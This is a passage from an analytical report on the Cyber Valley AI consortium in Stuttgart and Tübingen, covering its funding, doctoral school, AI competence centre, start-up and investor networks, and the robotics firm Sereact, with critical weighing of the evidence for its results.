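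The clearest growth is in doctoral training. The partners started the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS) in July 2017. Its students work under supervisors at MPI-IS and the two universities, in fields such as machine learning, robotics and computer vision. In less than five years the school had received more than 2,000 applications and had 217 students, more than twice as many as promised. That figure is almost five years old, so the present number may be quite different.

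The state's contribution to the school, 5.3 million euros over twelve years, is small for 217 students. It comes to about 440,000 euros a year, or some 2,000 per student. That might pay for coordination, courses and travel but not for salaries, which must come largely from the institutions and the supervisors' grants. Some of the students would probably have taken a doctorate in Stuttgart or Tübingen without the school.

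### How the Research Fund works

The industrial partners finance the Research Fund. Scientists propose projects on subjects they choose, and the Public Advisory Board reviews them. In its chronology, Cyber Valley calls these "free research projects".

This prevents the companies that pay from choosing the topics, but not necessarily from influencing which proposals are selected. A company cannot order a study of its own braking systems, for example, but if company representatives had a say in the final selection, they could favour proposals closer to their business. The chronology does not identify who makes that selection or give the size of the fund, so the freedom it describes is mainly that researchers can propose their own topics.

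### The Tübingen AI Center and federal policy

In October 2018 the federal research ministry chose Tübingen as one of four places for its new AI competence centres, which were to play an important part in the national AI strategy then being prepared. By January 2022 Cyber Valley counted five such centres, and by June 2024 the state's science ministry counted six. At the Tübingen AI Center, groups from the university and MPI-IS work on learning systems. The centre also belongs to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium developing an open-source language model for all European languages.

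Since 2022 the centre has had permanent funding of just under 20 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the state, according to the 2025 and 2026 budget report of the state's science ministry, the Wissenschaftsministerium Baden-Württemberg. Permanence matters because many of the research groups have money for only a few years. The companies' payments into the consortium are separate from the centre's budget. The state's 433 million euros for Cyber Valley includes only the state's half of this funding.

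The clusters of excellence are a separate source of federal money, though Cyber Valley's own account tends to blur the distinction. They are funded through the Excellence Strategy, a national competition open to all universities and to large research projects in any field. The federal government pays 75% of the budget and the states pay 25%. The budget rose from 533 million to 687 million euros a year in 2026. In September 2018 Stuttgart won two clusters, one for simulation with large amounts of data and one for computer-based design and construction in architecture. Tübingen won one for the use of machine learning in science. In its chronology, Cyber Valley describes this as a decision "in favor of Cyber Valley". But the universities won the clusters in their own names, for a limited period, and could have applied without the consortium.

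Federal AI policy has therefore given Tübingen the lasting task of doing basic research on learning systems in one of the national competence centres. Stuttgart has no such centre, and its universities and institutes get federal money for AI research mainly by competing for it, as with the two clusters.

It is harder to judge how important the Tübingen centre is to the federal government. Cem Özdemir, then the federal research minister, visited it in early 2025 and called the competence centres "crucial for our technological sovereignty in AI", by which he meant Europe's ability to develop the technology itself. According to the Tübingen AI Center's own report of the visit, its researchers considered a national AI strategy urgently necessary, although the government had chosen Tübingen as part of such a strategy more than six years earlier. They also asked for flexible access to computing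 power and for fast funding of specially assembled teams that could build large models for public use. Matthias Bethge, the centre's director, said that a billion euros a year, more than 50 times the centre's annual budget, "could make a lot of things possible" and that Germany was "ten times too slow".

Özdemir praised the centre while serving in a government that left office in May 2025, so the permanent funding is better evidence of the centre's position than his speech. He now leads the state government, which pays the other half of that funding.

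### connAIx in Heilbronn

The state's newest large commitment is connAIx, a research school for applied AI in Heilbronn, north of Stuttgart. KIT and the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen signed an agreement with the state government in January 2026 to found it. KIT's *connAIx State Graduate Center for Applied AI Founded* (2026) describes plans for ten professorships, four of them from KIT, with 60 doctoral students and 20 postdoctoral researchers. They are to work on applications in fields such as robotics, chip design and cybersecurity. The state will pay up to 30 million euros a year once the building is ready in 2029.

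The three universities belong to the Innovation Campus, so connAIx draws on the same institutions as Cyber Valley. But MPI-IS is not a founder of connAIx, which emphasises use in industry. The professors' jobs will also differ. In a 2025 reply about the planned centre, printed by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state government said it wanted the posts to give particular weight to supervising doctorates, and noted that existing law already allows research professorships with less teaching.

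At full funding the school would receive three times as much from the state each year as the Tübingen AI Center does now. It complements IMPRS-IS by training people for applied work, but it could also compete with Stuttgart and Tübingen for staff and state money. In July 2026 Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Top-Job in Heilbronn* reported that the state had recruited a Leibniz Prize-winning climate researcher as the first director of its new centre for AI applications in Heilbronn. The centre appears to be connAIx.

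## The start-up network and the move from research to business

More than 100 start-ups belong to the Cyber Valley Start-up Network. Some grew out of research at the partner institutions, but a company can also qualify through its location. Cyber Valley does not publish how many members are spin-offs, how many people they employ or how many have failed. The best-documented success is Sereact, a robotics company from the University of Stuttgart that has raised more than $140 million and sells to BMW and Daimler Truck.

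### How the Start-up Network works

To join the network, a start-up must work on intelligent systems and have a connection to Cyber Valley. According to Cyber Valley's *Start-up Network*, the connection can be either a headquarters in Baden-Württemberg or a founder who works or once worked or studied at a partner institution. The location rule was narrower in the network's first year, when the headquarters had to be in the Stuttgart–Tübingen region (Cyber Valley, 2020).

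Because of high demand, Cyber Valley now turns away start-ups that have "no existing connection" to it, so a headquarters in Baden-Württemberg may no longer be enough in practice. Members also have to pass a yearly review of whether they still meet the conditions.

In 2021 the consortium's Executive Board decided on admissions to the start-up network, according to Cyber Valley's *Four new AI companies* (2021). An employee of Cyber Valley GmbH now runs the network, and it is unclear whether the board still makes the final decision on admissions.

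Members can attend talks and meet-ups, appear on Cyber Valley's website and use the network's logo. The company also arranges pitch sessions with investors and introduces start-ups to larger firms that might try their products. The published terms include no membership fee or stake in the start-ups, so Cyber Valley apparently earns nothing when a member succeeds. A university or the Max Planck Society could still have its own licence agreement with a spin-off.

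### What the number of members measures

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | 7 |
| October 2021 | 29 |
| December 2021 | 30 |
| June 2024 | 67 |
| April 2025 | 94 |
| May 2026 | More than 100 |

The first figure comes from Hannover Messe's *Swabian ‘Cyber Valley’ networks AI startups*, and the April 2025 figure comes from the science ministry's reply to the state parliament. The network grew fastest between June 2024 and April 2025, by almost three members a month, compared with an average of little more than one a month in the previous two and a half years. Growth seems to have slowed since, possibly because of the restriction on new applicants.

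The Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg's *Bald 70 KI-Ausgründungen* ("Soon 70 AI spin-offs") (2024), a June press release, wrongly calls all 67 members of the network spin-offs. In the same release, Olschowski, the science minister, says the newcomers include "existing young companies" as well as firms started by AI researchers.

Four different kinds of company joined the network in October 2021. Cyber Valley described Sereact as a spin-off of the University of Stuttgart and Quantum Gaming, which develops AI characters for computer games, as a spin-off of the University of Tübingen. It gave no academic origin for the other two. One makes sensors that count people anonymously, and the other makes a device that monitors posture at the desk. In its news, Cyber Valley has also welcomed Showzone, a Swiss presentation software company, to what it calls its ecosystem.

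In June 2026, Cyber Valley presented eight companies at a technology conference in Heilbronn, including Optocycle, Tabularis.AI and Yugen Space. According to Cyber Valley (2026), all eight emerged from MPI-IS, KIT or the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen. The total number of companies that came from Cyber Valley's partners is probably a good deal higher, since these eight were only the ones on one panel.

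Survival is just as hard to judge, because Cyber Valley reports only the current number of members. Companies can leave at the yearly review, so a rise of 30 could mean that 30 joined and none left, or that 40 joined and ten left.

There are no published figures for jobs either, although Michael Black, speaking for Cyber Valley in 2020, said its primary goal had always been "to create the jobs of the future" in the region. AI xpress, a much smaller founders' centre in nearby Böblingen, reported 52 young companies with 165 employees and a turnover of 16 million euros after five years, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Fünf Jahre AI xpress*. That is about three employees per company. If Cyber Valley's members were of similar size, 100 of them would employ about 300 people, though a handful of large ones could raise the total substantially.

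Investors have put more than one billion euros into start-ups "connected to Cyber Valley's broader ecosystem in recent years", according to Cyber Valley's *2020* (2026), part of the anniversary series. The article does not list the companies or specify the years, and the "broader ecosystem" may extend beyond the network. The ministry's 2024 release mentions 65 million euros for NEURA Robotics, 40 million for MARKT-PILOT, which helps manufacturers set prices for spare parts, and 4.8 million for Octomind, a software-testing company. With Sereact's $140 million, the known investments add up to roughly a quarter of the billion. The ministry does not link any of its three examples to a research institution, so the money is better evidence that the region is a good place to run an AI company than that research is successfully moving from the laboratory into business.

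### Sereact, from the university to the factory

Ralf Gulde and Marc Tuscher did AI research at the University of Stuttgart before founding Sereact in 2021. The company joined the Start-up Network that October with a product that let robots handle goods in supply chains.

Industrial robots traditionally repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Sereact's software, Cortex, turns instructions in ordinary language into movements, so an operator can give a robot a new task without writing code. The latest version generates several possible movements from the robot's current position. It tests each one in a learned simulation of how objects behave and scores it for stability, risk and efficiency before moving the robot. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sereact raises $110M to scale AI ‘robotic brain’* (2026), competitors depend more on models that go directly from camera image and instruction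 to movement.

Sereact raised $5 million in 2023, 25 million euros in January 2025 and $110 million in April 2026. By then it had more than 200 systems in use across Europe, which had picked up over a billion items. About one request in 53,000 needed remote help from a person. These are the company's own figures, but its customers make them somewhat more credible. The Next Web's *Sereact raises $110 million Series B to build robots* (2026) stresses that BMW and Daimler Truck use the robots in normal production, where a failure can stop the line, and not just in trials.

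Cyber Valley's contribution is less clear. BMW, Sereact's customer, is a core partner of Cyber Valley, so the network may have helped the two meet, but no public account describes such an introduction. None of the investors that SiliconANGLE names for the 2026 round was among the five founding members of Cyber Valley's Investor Network. The firmest link between Sereact and Cyber Valley is that the University of Stuttgart employed Sereact's founders. Sereact is also about to expand abroad, with an office and new staff in Boston, so some of its new jobs will be outside the region.

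Two other members are at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, chose Ontic Labs and Feyer as two of ten European teams for a competition to develop technologies beyond today's AI models. Cyber Valley (2026) puts the funding, which is public money for further research, at three million euros. It will take years to see whether customers want the results.

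### The Investor Network and the AI Incubator

The Investor Network brings venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, together with scientists who might found one. It started in September 2020 with five members:

- Atlantic Labs, from Berlin
- BMW i Ventures, the carmaker's venture fund, with offices in California and Munich
- Grazia Equity, from Stuttgart
- Gründermotor, also from Stuttgart
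- IT-Farm, from Tokyo and Palo Alto

The network's members promised to advise scientists through workshops, tutorials and talks. The network is not a fund, and its members did not commit to investing any particular sum. By May 2026 Cyber Valley counted more than 40 "investor partners and friends", a term that can include firms that only visit occasionally.

Alex Diehl, who helped to set up the network and now advises Cyber Valley GmbH, said in 2026 that the region's excellent researchers had had almost no contact with experienced founders. Without early advice, they risked destroying a company before it started through mistakes in dividing up shares or raising money. Investors got "a front-row seat to the next frontier of innovation", sometimes before the scientists had written any commercial software.

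Marischka and Wetzel criticise such a campus for mainly creating good conditions for venture capital, and their criticism fits this arrangement rather well, because publicly funded researchers meet investors while their ideas are still cheap to invest in. Diehl would presumably reply that the ideas would otherwise stay in the laboratory, which is plausible for researchers who knew no investors. BMW has the most varied role of anyone involved, since it votes in the consortium, its fund advises founders and its factories use a member's robots.

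The AI Incubator is a short course for people who have an idea but usually no company yet. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung pays for it and MPI-IS organises it. Participants learn about public funding, AI regulation, market analysis and pitching, and at the end they present their ideas to a jury. In June 2026 the speakers included representatives of Bosch's venture fund and Grazia Equity.

The course lasted eight weeks in 2024, but the programme that Cyber Valley (2026) published for the ninth batch in October 2026 had four training days and a final presentation within two weeks. The first seven batches reached more than 150 people, and seven teams presented in the eighth. The incubator's value is hard to estimate because the number of participants who went on to found a company is not public. Participants may also have benefited from learning quickly that an idea would not sell.

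### What Amazon and Bosch built in Tübingen

Amazon's research centre, which provoked the protests described earlier, is operating. Amazon had announced work there on fairness, privacy, computer vision and causality (methods that distinguish causes from correlations). In November 2025 it was still advertising for senior scientists in Tübingen (Amazon, 2025). The incubator's seventh batch gave its final presentation in the centre's building, so the centre has some contact with local founders.

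Amazon's closest tie to public research is a separate agreement with the Max Planck Society. In May 2022 the two founded a Science Hub, Amazon's first outside the United States, initially for five years. Amazon's payment for the first year was just under 700,000 euros, according to Max Planck Society figures. By comparison, all the industrial partners together supported Cyber Valley's research groups with 7.5 million euros from 2018 to 2022, or 1.5 million a year, according to Cyber Valley (2021).

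The hub began with four Max Planck institutes, including MPI-IS. It pays for doctoral students and joint projects, and lets Max Planck scientists work part-time at Amazon. One early project aimed to create a three-dimensional image of a customer's body to show how clothes would fit and so reduce returns. Another set of five doctoral fellowships dealt with causality. The agreement regulates who owns the resulting inventions, but the Max Planck Society's description does not include the terms. The hub will end in 2027 unless the partners extend it.

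It is doubtful whether Bosch's larger project exists as planned. In 2019 Bosch wanted to buy a plot of about 12,000 square metres and build an "AI Campus" for some 700 specialists, who were to move in at the end of 2022. Cyber Valley put the investment at about 35 million euros. By January 2020 it had risen to 100 million euros, according to Channel Post MEA's *Bosch plans to invest 100 million euros in an AI campus*, and the planned campus included space for start-ups and public research institutions as well as Bosch's staff.

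There seems to be no announcement that the Bosch building opened. In December 2021 Bauer, then the science minister, said that Amazon and Bosch had "set up shop directly on campus", but Amazon's centre did not open until 2023, so the remark is poor evidence that the Bosch building was finished.

The planned start-up campus may be taking the place of Bosch's project. Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus* places it on the large building plot at the Obere Viehweide, the science park above the town, with more than 1,000 workplaces "instead of 700". Bosch's project was also for 700, and the newspaper lists Robert Bosch among the article's topics. The connection is only an inference, and Bosch could have found room for its researchers elsewhere in Tübingen.

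### The planned start-up campus

The start-up campus is a project of the Tübingen-Reutlingen technology park, which belongs to L-Bank, the state's development bank. On 24 July 2026 a jury chose a design by the Tübingen firm 121 Architekten and two partner firms. L-Bank's *Mehr Raum für KI-Unternehmen* (2026) describes three buildings with a total floor area of about 24,000 square metres, nearly four times the size of Cyber Valley 1. A central square is to have room for shared offices, conferences and restaurants. The architects had to leave the floor plans flexible because nobody knows how much space young companies will need in a few years.

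Mayer, Cyber Valley GmbH's managing director, called the campus "urgently needed infrastructure". The park's existing buildings have been almost full for more than 20 years, which supports Mayer's argument, though many of the tenants work in biotechnology and medicine rather than AI. The 1,000 workplaces are planned desk space, not jobs that companies have promised to create. L-Bank's announcement includes no price or opening date.

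### How observers judged the results in 2026

Cyber Valley celebrated its tenth anniversary early, on 9 September 2026 in Tübingen. The University of Tübingen's *Celebrating ten years of the Cyber Valley Innovation Campus* (2026) listed Minister-President Özdemir and Mayor Palmer among the planned speakers. Südwest Presse's *Zehn Jahre Cyber Valley in Tübingen* reported that Palmer appealed to industry. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum*, published the same day, described the research as excellent, products as rare and the overall record as mixed.

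People who helped to build Cyber Valley see it more favourably. Asked to name the Investor Network's biggest success, Diehl said "we've ignited a cultural movement" and cited researchers' growing interest in founding companies, investment from abroad and "several exits" (sales of start-ups or their shares). Diehl did not name a company or a product, and claimed only that Cyber Valley had achieved "some international relevance, at least to a degree".

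The two judgements can both be true, because a region can have many more willing founders and still few products. The newspaper's judgement about products is better supported so far. Sereact is a clear exception, but Cyber Valley has published little that shows how many others there are.

The strongest reason to be patient with the start-up network is that it has had little time to produce results. Black said at the fifth anniversary in 2021 that the first phase had been about laying foundations and that the next would be about "spinning off companies, nurturing them, helping them grow". Most of the network's members joined after 2021, and Sereact needed almost five years from its founding to its first large investment round.
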